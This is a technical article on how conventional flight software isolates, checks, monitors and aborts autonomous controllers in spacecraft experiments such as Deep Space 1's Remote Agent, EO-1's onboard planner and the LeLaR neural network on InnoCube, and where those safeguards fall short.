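# Safety nets in conventional flight software for autonomous flight experiments: how they abort a trial and how much assurance they give

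## Why an experimental controller flies under the guard of older software

A safety net for an autonomous flight experiment is the set of conventional safeguards that limit, monitor and, if necessary, stop new software while it controls a real spacecraft or aircraft. The new software may be a planner that makes its own schedule or a neural network that steers. It chooses the vehicle's actions itself, and its developers have not yet tested it enough to let it fly alone. The experiment therefore gets control for a few minutes or a few days, while the ordinary flight software keeps running and can take control back.

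### Flight software and its emergency plans

Flight software is the conventional, tested program that runs the vehicle and communicates with its hardware. It performs some tasks in a continuous loop. On InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German research satellite, the pointing software reads the sensors once a second, estimates which way the satellite faces and how fast it is turning, and sends a correction to the reaction wheels. When one of these small flywheels speeds up, the satellite turns the other way. Flight software also carries out commands from the ground. Operators often send these as a stored sequence, a list of commands with a time for each, because the spacecraft will be out of contact when many of them must run.

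Spacecraft are routinely out of contact with the ground. Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, give eight ten-minute contacts a day as typical for a satellite in low Earth orbit, which leaves it alone for more than 22 hours a day. Some deep-space missions have one contact a week, or fewer. Distance also delays signals, and extra antennas cannot shorten that delay. Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, imagines a valve on the Saturn probe Cassini that fails to close after a rise in tank pressure. Cassini's signals took well over an hour to reach Earth, so the tank could approach a catastrophic pressure before the first bad reading arrived, and nobody could go to Saturn to repair the probe.

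Spacecraft therefore carry fault protection, flight software that detects dangerous conditions and responds with prepared actions. Morgan describes how engineers build it at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which developed Cassini and many other planetary probes. A monitor compares a measured value with a limit, may wait until several consecutive readings violate it, and then triggers a response. JPL's general rule is to put a response on board only where people on the ground could not act in time, and it leaves diagnosis to them.

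The general-purpose response to a fault is safe mode. The spacecraft switches off nonessential equipment, turns to an attitude that keeps its temperatures safe, changes to an antenna that needs less precise pointing, stops the sequence it was running and waits for its operators. Some monitors check for continued activity, such as incoming commands, instead of checking a value. Each command from Earth reset a timer on Cassini, usually to several days. If the timer ran out, the software put the spacecraft into safe mode, waited 15 hours for a command, and then began swapping radio parts until a command got through.

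Conventional fault protection was not designed with an experimental controller in mind. Morgan notes that it usually does not have to cover design errors in hardware or software, or mistakes by operators, and that its designers assume one fault at a time. A flawed autonomous program is a design error that issues commands much as an operator would, so it resembles the cases that the requirements usually leave out. Some flight software exceeds these requirements, such as that on NASA's Earth Observing One (EO-1) satellite, which rejects dangerous commands from any source. But Cichy and colleagues call EO-1's fault protection "not foolproof", and they wanted their experiment never to command a hazardous situation, even if they believed the fault protection would rescue the satellite.

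### Goals in place of commands

*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) quotes NASA's distinction between automation, which follows instructions planned in advance, and autonomy, the capacity to achieve goals independently of external control. A stored sequence is automation, so engineers can read every command in it before they send it and run it first on a testbed, a ground copy or simulation of the vehicle. An autonomous experiment has no fixed list of commands to check in advance. Three trials show what replaces that list.

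The Remote Agent, a planning, execution and fault-diagnosis program from JPL and NASA's Ames Research Center, commanded the Deep Space 1 probe in an experiment between 17 and 21 May 1999. According to *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the program's standing goals were an hour of navigation work every day and at most twelve hours of ion engine thrust, and it worked out the turns, pictures and engine commands.

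The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment put planning and image-analysis software on EO-1 in 2003, and the software began operating on board in January 2004, according to the *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes a typical case in which the software photographs Mount Etna, detects fresh lava in the image, and plans another picture without waiting for ground controllers.

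LeLaR, short for the German for "learning attitude control", is a neural network from the University of Würzburg that controls the InnoCube satellite's reaction wheels. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (*LeLaR*, 2025) trained it entirely in simulation and first let it rotate the satellite on 30 October 2025, during a ground contact of about nine minutes.

The planners and the network both issue commands that their developers cannot see in advance, but for different reasons. For the Remote Agent and EO-1, people wrote models of the spacecraft and its rules, and a search program assembled plans from them. A Remote Agent plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute on board and depended on the state of the probe at the time. For LeLaR, the team wrote a reward function, a formula that scores each step, instead of steering rules. Training then adjusted the network over many simulated manoeuvres until it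 scored well.

This difference is easy to overstate. Bernard and colleagues argue that their program was the same kind of software as ordinary attitude control or fault protection, which also act on the spacecraft's current state rather than on a direct order, and that testing can build confidence in all of them. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) point out that a trained network is typically fixed once training ends and gives the same output for the same input.

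An autonomous program can meet a vast range of situations, and it is hard to predict what it will do in each. Bernard and colleagues concede that checking them all would take an unmanageable number of tests. Hobbs and colleagues report that mathematical proofs of good behaviour for neural networks still work only for small problems and short stretches of time. They also criticize the common practice in traditional testing of feeding the software recorded data. A recording does not respond to the controller's commands, so this kind of test cannot show a small error that grows because each command makes the next situation slightly worse.

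### The trust gap

The remaining remedy is to fly the controller, but that is difficult because of what Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues call the "trust gap". Most of them are at the Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit that does research for government space programmes. They write that autonomous systems are "insufficiently tested to be trusted, yet insufficiently trusted to receive extensive testing ...".

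The idea comes from the 2022 paper on readiness levels, which gives the reasons for it. No ground facility can reproduce space completely, and mistakes in orbit are expensive. In the worst case, a collision throws off debris that causes further collisions. These limits and risks discourage anyone from launching a prototype to see how it behaves. But some behaviour shows up only in flight. InnoCube's reaction wheels ignored commands for up to about 20 seconds after switch-on, and their measured speeds sometimes jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute. The training simulation included neither effect, so testing in it could not have shown that LeLaR would cope with both, as it did in flight.

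Experimental controllers in earlier projects tended to get little flight time. Djebko and colleagues describe a predecessor on OPS-SAT, a small European Space Agency satellite, in which a learned controller was to adjust the output of a conventional one. The learned system had full control only in simulation and ground tests. The Remote Agent began as part of Deep Space 1's flight software. In March 1997 the project adopted the software of an earlier mission, Mars Pathfinder, and reduced the Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days.

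Operators can gain trust in the software without risk by letting it choose actions but not carry them out, then comparing its choices with their own. Operators of NASA's Mars rovers introduced AEGIS, a program that picks science targets, by letting it go one step further towards a real observation each time. This is sensible when there is time for it. But while the software only makes suggestions, its choices don't affect what it encounters next, so the test has the same limitation as one that uses recorded data.

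A safety net lets operators fly a new controller without first settling whether it is any good. Hobbs and colleagues wrote in 2022 that operators will have the confidence to let the autonomy run if the vehicle can recognise that an activity is heading toward danger in time to end it safely. Their example is the Mars rover Curiosity, whose fault protection checks the rover's state eight times a second during a drive and stops the drive if, say, the rover tilts too far. Operators still need evidence that the net will act in time if the controller performs badly, but the net is usually smaller and simpler than the controller, and more like software they already know how to test.

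### The parts of a net

Engineers have to isolate the new software before the experiment starts so that it cannot reach the hardware directly, overwrite the flight software's memory or use up its computing time. The Remote Agent exchanged messages with the rest of Deep Space 1 through a single interface program, and EO-1's experiment ran on a second processor.

An isolated experiment can affect the rest of the spacecraft only by issuing commands, and conventional code runs **command checks** on each one before it takes effect. It may refuse the command or reduce it to a hard limit that the experiment cannot exceed; InnoCube has such limits on wheel speed and torque. A more elaborate checker looks for a safe substitute. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a design in which a neural network proposes an action and a second program either passes it on or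 alters it until it is safe. In this approach, called runtime assurance, a trusted monitor and fallback keep an untrusted controller within safe bounds while it operates.

Commands that are each acceptable can together put the vehicle in a dangerous state, and hardware does not always carry out commands correctly. **Monitors** therefore check the vehicle itself. On InnoCube, a separate module runs in parallel with the control loop and compares the satellite's measurements, including its rotation rate, with limits that operators can change from the ground. A trip occurs when a monitor detects a broken limit and starts to end the experiment. A false trip ends a trial that was in no danger, while a missed trip is a danger that gets a late response or none.

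The **abort** takes control away from the experiment. One command from the ground or from the fault protection was enough to abort the Remote Agent experiment. The **fallback** is whatever has control afterwards, and which fallback works depends on the vehicle. InnoCube goes idle and sends no commands to its wheels and magnetic coils. It can do this because it has solar panels on all its long sides and collects enough power even while tumbling. A satellite that must keep one panel facing the Sun needs safe mode or a conventional controller that can take over at once. An aircraft cannot idle in mid-air, so its fallback is often a pilot.

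Most of the software that guards these experiments is older than the experiments themselves, but not all of it. EO-1's fault protection had been through its own conventional test programme before the experiment arrived. InnoCube's team wrote a new monitoring module, the Safety Cage, for the LeLaR trial and added it to the satellite's existing fault detection. The module used a conventional method, but its code was new, so the team had to get both the controller and the Safety Cage right.

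### What a trial under a net can answer

The vehicle's safety, the experiment's success, and the controller's fitness to fly without the safety net are separate questions, and they can have different answers after the same flight. The EO-1 team deliberately separated the first two. With little time and staff for testing, Cichy and colleagues concentrated on safety, writing that a missed image would be "unfortunate although tolerable" but that endangering the satellite would not be. The Remote Agent met all its test objectives on Deep Space 1 despite a couple of bugs that appeared in flight. If it had failed on the first morning and stayed off, the experiment would have been a disappointment, but the spacecraft would have been just as safe.

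Showing that an experimental controller is fit to fly alone is much harder. The scale in the 2022 paper on readiness levels puts a flight trial, possibly with runtime assurance, at level 7 of 9. Level 9 requires successful operations in several programmes, but the paper allows runtime assurance to remain even at that level, so some controllers may never have to fly without it.

LeLaR's first flight shows that a controller can succeed in a trial without being fit to fly unguarded. The network brought InnoCube to within one degree of its target in 114 seconds and held it there for more than four and a half minutes, which is strong evidence that the experiment worked. However, the wheels were capped at a small fraction of the speed available in training, so the flight did not show how the network would behave at higher wheel speeds. The training had also set no limit on how fast the satellite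 could spin. Djebko and colleagues recognised that on a longer turn the network might exceed the Safety Cage's limit and trigger an immediate shutdown, and they retrained it before the main series of tests.

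## Isolating the experiment and switching it off

Deep Space 1 ran the Remote Agent on the same processor as the flight software meant to guard against it, with only software separating the two. The most important part of that separation was the RAX (Remote Agent Experiment) manager, a conventional interface program that carried all messages between them.

### One program between the experiment and the spacecraft

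The manager passed commands from the Remote Agent to the flight software and sensor information back. Engineers wrote it in C, like the rest of the flight software, and delivered it in December 1997, ten months before launch. The Remote Agent's developers wrote their program in Lisp. They first ran it with the real flight software in November 1998, on a high-fidelity simulator, when the probe was already in space with the manager aboard.

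Bernard and colleagues list three control messages that the manager handled. The start message made the manager unpack the Remote Agent from a compressed file and give it control. The stop message ended a normal run cleanly, and the abort message killed the Remote Agent's process if the manager had detected something abnormal. While the experiment was off, the manager discarded all messages addressed to it. The other flight programs could therefore send the same messages whether or not the Remote Agent was running, and they needed no special mode for the experiment.

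Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that, on a single command from the ground or from fault protection, the manager immediately stopped all communication between the Remote Agent and the flight software, and then stopped the Remote Agent's process. If the manager had tried to stop the process first, a process that was slow to end, or did not end at all, could have kept commanding the spacecraft. With communication cut, it could only waste memory and processor time. Nayak and colleagues write that this tight control was an important factor in convincing the Deep Space 1 project that controllers could easily take the spacecraft back.

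Cutting communication blocks further commands but does not undo those already sent. If the Remote Agent has just started the ion engine, the engine keeps thrusting after the abort until another program turns it off.

### Which program responds to a fault first

The flight was partly a test of the Remote Agent's own fault diagnosis and repair, so Deep Space 1 had two programs that might respond to the same fault. This can be dangerous because uncoordinated repairs can easily interfere with each other. For example, the motors that swivelled the engine nozzle shared an electronics board with the motors that turned the solar panels. Switching the board off and on could restore contact with the engine motors, but it also interrupted control of the panels.

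The team avoided such conflicts by setting the Remote Agent's thresholds slightly lower than those of fault protection. The Remote Agent therefore responded first to a developing fault, perhaps by resetting a device or repeating a command. Fault protection tripped only if the repair failed or took too long. It then ended the experiment and dealt with the fault alone.

Fault protection can keep its ordinary limits under this arrangement, so it trips no later than usual. However, it may take over a spacecraft that the Remote Agent has left half repaired, in a configuration that the designers of the standard responses did not expect. The arrangement also helps only with faults that fault protection can detect, so a bad decision by the planner will not cause a trip if it pushes no measured value past a limit.

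The experiment could continue after some internal failures. When a plan failed, the Remote Agent put the spacecraft into a standby state and computed a new plan. The flight software did not treat this state as a fault, so a failed plan did not needlessly end the experiment.

The flight did not test the handover to fault protection. The team simulated all the faults in its flight scenarios by feeding the Remote Agent false readings. Ground controllers, not fault protection, stopped the first of the two runs, and the second finished with the normal stop message.

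### Two remaining routes to harm

Because a single command could disable the Remote Agent completely, the team concluded that it could endanger the spacecraft only by using too many resources or issuing improper commands. The risk of improper commands lasted as long as the experiment was running, so each subsystem's engineers reviewed the commands that the Remote Agent had issued in rehearsals of the planned scenarios, and the team checked them automatically against the spacecraft's operating rules.

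The project limited the Remote Agent to 32 of the probe's 128 megabytes of working memory, 16 megabytes of file space and 45% of the processor's time. Nobody knew then whether the program would fit. Its developers removed the compiler, the debugger and other parts of the Lisp system that it did not need in flight, and its memory use then peaked at about 29 megabytes in ground tests. It used about 20% of the processor's time while carrying out a plan, and 45% when it was also computing the next one.

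The operating system enforced the limits on processor time by giving the Remote Agent a very low priority, just below the program that ran stored command sequences. A low-priority task gets the processor only when no higher-priority task needs it, so an endless loop in the planner should not have delayed the stored sequences or anything ranked above them.

Priority does not protect memory or radio capacity in the same way, because other programs cannot use what one program has already taken. Radio capacity matters for the abort because operators need telemetry to see that something is wrong. The Remote Agent normally sent about 10 bits per second over a link that carried about 4,000, but a malfunction could have made it send far more. The team tested overuse by having the Remote Agent run a script that deliberately used up memory, processor time and downlink capacity. This was a sensible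 test because it did not depend on finding a bug that would cause the overuse. Both papers describe the script, but neither gives measurements from the test.

The conclusion that only two routes remained depends on several assumptions about the manager, the operating system and the processor. The project's records give some reason to doubt those assumptions.

The manager has to receive the abort command and act on it. Only 22 of the project's 580 problem reports concerned the manager, which fits its modest job. But in the second flight run, a sensor message disappeared between the flight software and the manager, and the team had not found the cause by the time it published its report in 2000. The loss gave the Remote Agent a wrong estimate of the ion engine's state, though the error turned out to be harmless. The abort command also reached the manager as a message, so a similar fault could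 perhaps have lost it too. Bernard and colleagues note that resending the readings at regular intervals would have avoided the problem. Repeating an abort command until telemetry confirms that the experiment has stopped would give the same protection.

The operating system has to enforce the priorities, and the Remote Agent's original design would have weakened them. Its Lisp system relied on a frequent wake-up signal at interrupt level, which interrupted whatever the processor was doing, however important. This violated the design principles of Deep Space 1's flight software, so the developers had to change the Lisp system substantially to use a slower signal from the flight software's own timing service.

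The operating system also has to keep the experiment out of other programs' memory, a danger missing from the team's list. The Lisp and C programs exchanged data through an interface that caused many problems early on, mostly because the two compilers made different assumptions about how data structures were laid out in memory. Extensive tests exposed these errors quickly, and the team fixed them. An undiscovered error of this sort could make a program overwrite memory belonging to the manager or to fault protection, and the abort might then no longer work. Neither paper describes a mechanism that would have blocked such a write.

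Finally, the safety net needs the processor to keep running. If an experiment crashes a processor they share, the manager and fault protection stop too, and only separate hardware can restart them. The team's two routes were a reasonable guide to what to test first, but calling them the only routes was too strong for an experiment that shared a computer with its safety net.

### Moving the experiment to a second processor

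EO-1 had two processors of the same type. One ran the spacecraft, and the other managed the solid-state recorder that stored its images. The Autonomous Sciencecraft team installed its software on the recorder's processor. The *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* names this choice as one of three factors that reduced the risk to the satellite. An endless loop in the planner could disrupt the recorder but could not take processor time from the main flight software.

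The experiment still shared the recorder's processor with flight software, and all of its tasks had lower priority. This protected the satellite but could leave the experiment short of processor time. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) describes a surge in processor load in February 2005 that kept the experiment from registering that an instrument cover had closed, so it sent the close command again. The repeated command did no harm, but the incident shows that a low-priority controller may act on old information when the processor is busiest.

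The experiment sent its commands through a program called the flight software bridge, which translated them into ordinary spacecraft commands. Operators could tell the bridge to block all of the experiment's commands, or to shut down some or all of the autonomy software. Telemetry showed whether the bridge was letting commands through, so operators could check that a block had taken effect. After each flight test in the validation campaign, the recorder's processor was also reset and restarted with its original software. A reset is more thorough than stopping a process, because stopping a process can leave damaged data in memory.

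Separate processors made one fault much easier to trace. In ground tests of a radio downlink, the main processor reset itself when the experiment sent commands, although this had never happened during the mission. This puzzled the engineers, because the experiment could affect that processor only through commands, and it had sent the usual ones. They then found that commands from the ground caused the same reset, so the fault was in the testbed. If the two programs had shared a processor, the engineers would also have had to consider memory errors and competition for processor time.

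### Two satellites in one

The European Space Agency (ESA) went further with OPS-SAT, a 10 by 10 by 30 centimetre satellite on which outside teams could try new software in orbit. Before launch, its project manager, David Evans, described the design as "two, separate satellites, more or less bolted together" (*European lab in the sky*, ROOM, 2015).

Experimenters used one half of the satellite, which had a fast computer running Linux, a camera and a precise pointing system. The other half was a basic satellite made of much less powerful commercial parts, most of which had already flown on other missions. It had its own computer, radio and power supply, and its job was to monitor the experiments and abort them when something went wrong. The satellite would then enter safe mode, in which the basic half only had to establish contact with the ground. Engineers could analyse the problem, restart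 the experimental computer and carry on.

The conventional half could also cut the power. *OPS-SAT (Operations nanoSatellite)*, an entry on the satellite mission reference site eoPortal, describes a design in which the conventional computer can switch off individual circuit boards. Another computer monitors the experimental equipment and controls its power and data connections. Cutting the power doesn't depend on the software under test, so it works even if a program ignores the stop message or its operating system has crashed.

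Cutting power is a safe response only if the satellite can do without the equipment being turned off. ESA therefore required OPS-SAT to be safe even with no processor running. It had to have enough power and stay at safe temperatures while tumbling, and be able to communicate with the ground in any orientation. The conventional half also had its own pointing system, which used magnetic coils and did not depend on the experimental computer. This system was accurate to only about 12 degrees, while the experimenters' system could point to well within one degree.

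The two halves still needed working connections, because a separate computer can stop an experiment only if its command reaches the power switch. The conventional computer sent its power-switching commands over I2C, a common type of data link. *Innovating ground software systems* (Marszk, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports that poor I2C performance was among the problems that delayed the satellite's entry into service. The design included more than one I2C link, so the power switches may not have been affected.

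Evans wrote in 2015 that the design had removed the "risk barrier", so experimenters could fly new software after limited testing. ESA likewise promised that controllers could always recover *OPS-SAT* if something went wrong. In practice ESA also required checks on every experiment's program files before they ran in orbit, as Marszk and colleagues describe, and the experiments ran with restricted rights on their own computer.

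OPS-SAT ran 285 experiments for 134 teams and kept operating until it re-entered the atmosphere on 22 May 2024. This record is good evidence for ESA's precautions as a whole but weaker evidence for the abort alone, because ground checks probably kept some faulty programs from reaching the satellite.

Even this degree of separation does not prevent improper commands, because an experiment in controlling a satellite has to be able to move the satellite, whichever computer it runs on. OPS-SAT's requirements gave experimenters open access to all onboard resources unless there was a safety reason to refuse it.

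### Who can stop a trial

Ground controllers can consider the purpose of a trial when deciding when to stop it. When a deadlock kept the Remote Agent from turning off the ion engine, controllers saw no apparent danger to the spacecraft, so they left the program running long enough to query it for information about the problem and then stopped it. An automatic abort at the first sign of trouble would have prevented them from getting that information.

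But ground controllers can act only when they have contact with the spacecraft. Deep Space 1 could not communicate while it was photographing asteroids for navigation. Configuration problems on board and radio noise at the ground stations delayed full two-way contact with OPS-SAT until about two months after launch. These difficulties support ESA's decision to require at least two independent communication routes for recovering the satellite.

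Onboard software can act without contact with the ground, but only on conditions that its designers thought to monitor. On Deep Space 1, fault protection and the manager did this, and the Remote Agent could also request its own abort. The Remote Agent tracked some power switches and data equipment that it did not control, so it could ask to be shut down if they entered a state that the experiment was not designed for. Such a request can end a trial before any harm is done, but designers of a safety net cannot rely on it because it comes from the software under test.

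The onboard guard can be much simpler than the computer it monitors. AstroForge, an asteroid-mining company, pairs each 2.2 GHz flight computer with a 100 MHz microcontroller. If the flight computer reports errors or stops communicating, the microcontroller can restart it. The microcontroller can also turn off the propulsion system in an emergency. Detecting a loss of communication requires little more than a timer, so this check needs no information about the flight computer's task.

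A timer could also end a whole trial after a fixed period, but the timers described for the Remote Agent and EO-1 covered single activities. EO-1's fault protection shut down an instrument that had been on too long. The Remote Agent's timer for stopping the ion engine was in the part of the experiment that carried out plans, and that part deadlocked. A timer reliably guards against a stuck program only if it runs outside that program.

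An independent timer for the whole trial would limit how long an undetected fault could last, even when the vehicle was out of contact. But the timer could expire regardless of what the vehicle was doing, so it might end the trial in the middle of a turn or with the engine running. Operators could reduce needless aborts by letting each command from Earth restart the timer, as on Cassini. The experiment would then continue only while operators kept sending commands before the timer expired.

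## Checking commands before they reach the hardware

An isolated experiment can still send dangerous commands. The Autonomous Sciencecraft software ran on EO-1's second processor, but it could have pointed the satellite's cameras at the Sun or left one on until it overheated. The team therefore placed checks at several points between an image request and the hardware that takes the image.

### An image request on its way down

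Some requests came from the ground and others arose on board. *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2006) gives the timings of one onboard request. On 7 May 2004 EO-1 photographed Mount Erebus, an Antarctic volcano, at 13:40 GMT. By 14:47 the image analysis had found increased heat. The planner took the next 16 minutes to schedule a second image, dropping one of another volcano, Stromboli, to make room. EO-1 took the new picture at 20:10.

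The planner, CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning), works on a timescale of tens of minutes. It inserts the new observation into the schedule, predicts how power, storage and instrument settings will change, and looks for conflicts, where the schedule breaks a rule in CASPER's model of the spacecraft. If two activities together would use more power than is available, CASPER can move or delete one of them. It keeps adjusting the schedule until no conflicts remain. A single observation involved more than 78 activities and took about eight minutes to plan on EO-1's slow processor, according to Sherwood, Chien and colleagues in *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*.

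CASPER also screened the requests themselves. It discarded any due to start within 40 minutes, because it needed time to resolve the conflicts they might cause. In November 2004, a mistake in the upload procedure gave it random memory contents instead of the next day's requests, and it went back to its existing plan.

The executive, SCL (Spacecraft Command Language), turns each planned activity into spacecraft commands and reacts within seconds. It receives data on the spacecraft's state four times a second. Before sending a command, SCL checks that the spacecraft is ready for it, for example that the radio is in the right mode and the battery holds enough energy. After sending it, SCL checks that the command arrived and, after a suitable delay, that it had the expected effect. SCL can delay a command if the spacecraft isn't ready and retry an important command that fails.

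SCL has more detailed information about the spacecraft's present state than CASPER, but it generally does not predict future states. For example, SCL can detect that the battery is too low for a command now, while CASPER can predict that this afternoon's plan will drain it.

SCL's messages then pass through the flight software bridge, which translates only a specified set of messages and so in effect excludes all others. It does not check whether a command is sensible.

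The flight software checks commands last, and it treats a command from SCL exactly like one from the ground. For example, its fault protection would abort a turn that pointed the instruments at the Sun. The team did not consider the flight software foolproof, so CASPER and SCL repeat many of its checks.

### How the team found the hazards

The team first had to learn how EO-1 normally operated. They took many of the rules from its operations documents. For example, to avoid overheating, the Hyperion camera could stay on for no more than 19 minutes and the Advanced Land Imager for no more than 60. They also read the list of fault protection monitors, because they reasoned that acceptable operations should never trigger one.

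They then had CASPER plan images that EO-1 had already taken, and compared its commands with those the ground team had sent. If two commands came in a different order, the developers might have overlooked a rule about one of them. This is a good way to find unwritten rules, but it needs a record of past operations, which a newly launched spacecraft would not have. EO-1 had one because it had been in orbit since November 2000.

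Past operations don't show everything that might go wrong, so the team consulted experts on each part of the spacecraft, including guidance, power, the recorder and Hyperion. According to Tran and colleagues, the experts studied the new software and the commands it would send, and listed the ways it might harm the satellite. For each hazard, the team considered a safeguard at four levels: the operators' procedures, CASPER, SCL and the flight software. It implemented every safeguard that took reasonable effort.

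The same list guided the ground tests. Cichy and colleagues report that the team wrote a separate checking program without consulting CASPER's or SCL's models. It read the spacecraft commands the software produced and checked whether they broke any safety or operating rule. Such a program can reveal a rule that CASPER's developers encoded wrongly, but not a hazard that the experts missed, because its rules came from the same reviews.

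### Overheating and sunlight

The team published its analysis of two hazards. The first was an instrument that overheats because it stays on too long. Operators looked for a switch-off command after each switch-on command and checked that the interval between them was short enough. In CASPER's model, both commands belonged to one activity of limited length, so a plan should always contain the pair. SCL timed the instrument and sent a switch-off command if it stayed on past the limit. Fault protection would also shut the instrument down if it stayed on too long.

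The operators and CASPER checked the plan, and SCL and fault protection checked the instrument. If a correct switch-off command gets lost on the way, the plan contains no error to find, and only the two timers can still prevent the overheating.

The second hazard was sunlight entering the instruments. Operators checked which way the satellite would face whenever the instrument covers were open. CASPER scheduled turns only when the covers were closed, since the instruments pointed at the Earth when the satellite wasn't turning. SCL blocked any turn from starting while the covers were open. If the covers were open and the instruments pointed near the Sun anyway, fault protection put the spacecraft into safe mode.

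CASPER and SCL enforced a stricter rule than the hazard requires. Many turns with open covers would not point the satellite near the Sun, but forbidding them all avoids having to calculate where the Sun will be. The rule restricts the satellite little, because it can easily close its covers before turning. Fault protection used a narrower condition, which makes sense because its response, safe mode, is so disruptive.

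Chien and colleagues explain that this repetition may still protect the spacecraft if one layer malfunctions. Operators cannot inspect commands in advance for an observation that CASPER adds in orbit, so that observation depends mainly on the other three levels. Those three were not fully independent, because the team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model.

### Four anomalies in flight

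Tran and colleagues describe four occasions in 2004 and 2005 when the checks or the planner reacted to something unexpected.

On 1 April 2004 the software was supposed to photograph Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, copy part of the image into memory, and analyse it for ice and, an hour later, for clouds. The copying succeeded, but a bug in the flight software's time code made SCL's confirmation check time out, so SCL treated the step as failed. It was too late for CASPER to withdraw the ice analysis, but SCL blocked it because the copied data appeared to be missing. CASPER still had time to remove the cloud analysis from the plan. To prevent a repeat, Tran and colleagues suggest checking several data points before concluding that a step has failed.

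They also say the incident demonstrates how the layers kept the software safe. The incident shows that SCL could stop an activity that CASPER was too slow to withdraw, but that activity would only have processed an image, and the image was there.

In mid-July 2004 SCL blocked a scheduled transmission of images to the ground. Its rule required the radio transceiver to show the correct voltage and current before it was switched on, but those readings became valid only afterwards. The testbed had no transceiver, and its simulated readings always showed the "on" values, so no ground test revealed the error. Operators started the transmission by hand, and the team deleted the rule. SCL had also kept the recorder from being erased because the images on it had not been sent, which protected them from the effects of the faulty rule.

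On 31 January 2005 EO-1 did not begin a scheduled ground contact. A few hours earlier, operators had made an unscheduled contact and switched on the satellite's transceiver. CASPER's model allowed the transceiver to change only from off to on or from on to off, so CASPER treated a plan to switch on a transceiver that was already on as a conflict and deleted the next contact to resolve it. The operators switched the transceiver off when they had finished, but CASPER did not restore the contact because adding it so close to its start time was risky. The team decided that removing the transceiver rule posed no risk to the spacecraft, and deleted it too.

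The 2006 paper treats such interventions as a general problem, because operators' actions reach the planner as unexplained changes in the spacecraft. A command that runs slightly early can cause similar trouble. CASPER counts the device's power twice, adding what the device is already drawing to the draw planned from its scheduled start. It may then delete later activities to fix a shortage that does not exist.

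In the fourth anomaly, in February 2005, SCL repeated the command to close the Advanced Land Imager's cover because of the surge in processor load. Closing a closed cover changes nothing, but repeating a command such as "turn ten degrees further" would be less safe. Tran and colleagues suggest using a second reading to confirm the cover's position. Hyperion's covers already had two readings, one showing whether they were open or closed and another showing how far they had opened.

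None of these four checks stopped a dangerous command. A timing bug, a wrong model, an operator's intervention and an overloaded processor made normal operations look like violations, and two of the four fixes were to delete a rule. Deleting those rules was reasonable because both were wrong, but a team under pressure to keep a mission running could also be tempted to delete a sound rule that often interferes with operations.

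### What the longer record adds

The four cases are a selection; the *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* counts about 25 anomalies up to July 2005, by which time the software had taken more than 3,000 images. Four of the anomalies led to lost images, with eleven lost in the one on 21 February 2005. While trying to separate two overlapping observations, CASPER had put the spacecraft into a state that conflicted with all later observations, and it kept deleting those observations. Operators noticed when the images they expected did not arrive.

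A related scheduling fault on 19 June 2005 provides the best evidence in favour of the checks. CASPER committed to opening the instrument covers without the matching command to close them, then passed on a command to turn the satellite back towards the Earth. SCL detected that the covers were open and closed them before allowing the turn. This was the sunlight hazard from the published analysis, and SCL's safeguard worked after CASPER's had failed. SCL stopped a command that broke a safety rule, but it did not necessarily save the instruments, because the turn might not have brought the Sun into view and fault protection was still in reserve.

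On 11 August 2004 a check made the opposite error, letting through a command to stop the recorder a couple of seconds too early. SCL had a rule against stopping the recorder while the instruments were still collecting data, but the command was scheduled so close to the instruments' own stop command that SCL's information about them was out of date. The team discovered this by reviewing the command sequence and corrected CASPER's model to leave a longer gap.

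It is harder to notice when a check wrongly passes a command than when it wrongly blocks one. A blocked command usually leaves an image or a ground contact missing, and somebody looks for the reason, whereas a wrongly passed command may leave no sign of the mistake unless it does damage. The published anomalies are therefore probably a better guide to how often the checks wrongly blocked commands than to how often they wrongly passed them.

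Sherwood and colleagues report that the first version of SCL's model contained many more safety rules than the final one. In early tests, slow telemetry and a busy processor delayed time-sensitive commands, so instruments came on late and stayed on too long. The extra seconds only produced unwanted data, but they show how a check can interfere with the timing it is meant to protect. The team simplified the model and left out several checks for time-critical commands. According to the validation report, SCL then issued those commands much as the original flight software ran a stored sequence.

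For those commands the satellite depended more heavily on fault protection, the layer the team had hoped not to rely on. The validation report describes 14 anomalies in detail, and the flight software did not have to reject a dangerous command from the experiment in any of them. That is a good result for the layers above it, but it means the anomalies provide almost no evidence of how well the last layer would have handled a bad command.

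### Harm from permitted commands

A command check compares a command with a rule, using the information the software has at that moment. It can fail because the rule is wrong, as in July 2004, or because the information is out of date, as in August. Even when it works correctly, it can miss harm caused by several commands that are each acceptable on their own.

Suppose a planner switches Hyperion on for 18 minutes, off for one minute, and on for another 18. Neither period exceeds the 19-minute limit, but the camera has had hardly any time to cool. Engineers could add a rule setting a minimum time between uses, but they would have to anticipate the problem first, and the number of possible command combinations grows much faster than the number of commands.

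A planner that predicts the effects of a whole sequence can catch some of these combinations, but only if its model includes the quantities involved. CASPER's model tracked only a handful of resources because the processor was too slow for more. It left out the momentum stored in the reaction wheels, which was complicated to manage because EO-1 had three wheels rather than four. The ground team managed it instead. CASPER therefore could not reject a plan for storing too much momentum in the wheels.

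The problem is worse for a controller like LeLaR, because a long series of wheel commands can make the satellite spin faster than its operators want even when each command is within the hard limits.

Checking commands cannot prevent harm that occurs without an improper command. In November 2003, the processor in EO-1's recorder reset itself because a routine that maintained the recorder's memory had not run on time. The flight software required the routine to run at least every eight seconds, but installing the experiment had given another task higher priority, and the routine got no processor time while EO-1 was taking an image.

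Measuring the quantity that matters avoids some of these difficulties. EO-1's fault protection monitored Hyperion's temperature as well as how long it had been on, and shut the camera down if it became too hot. In the example with two 18-minute periods, the temperature limit could stop the overheating even without a rule against that sequence.

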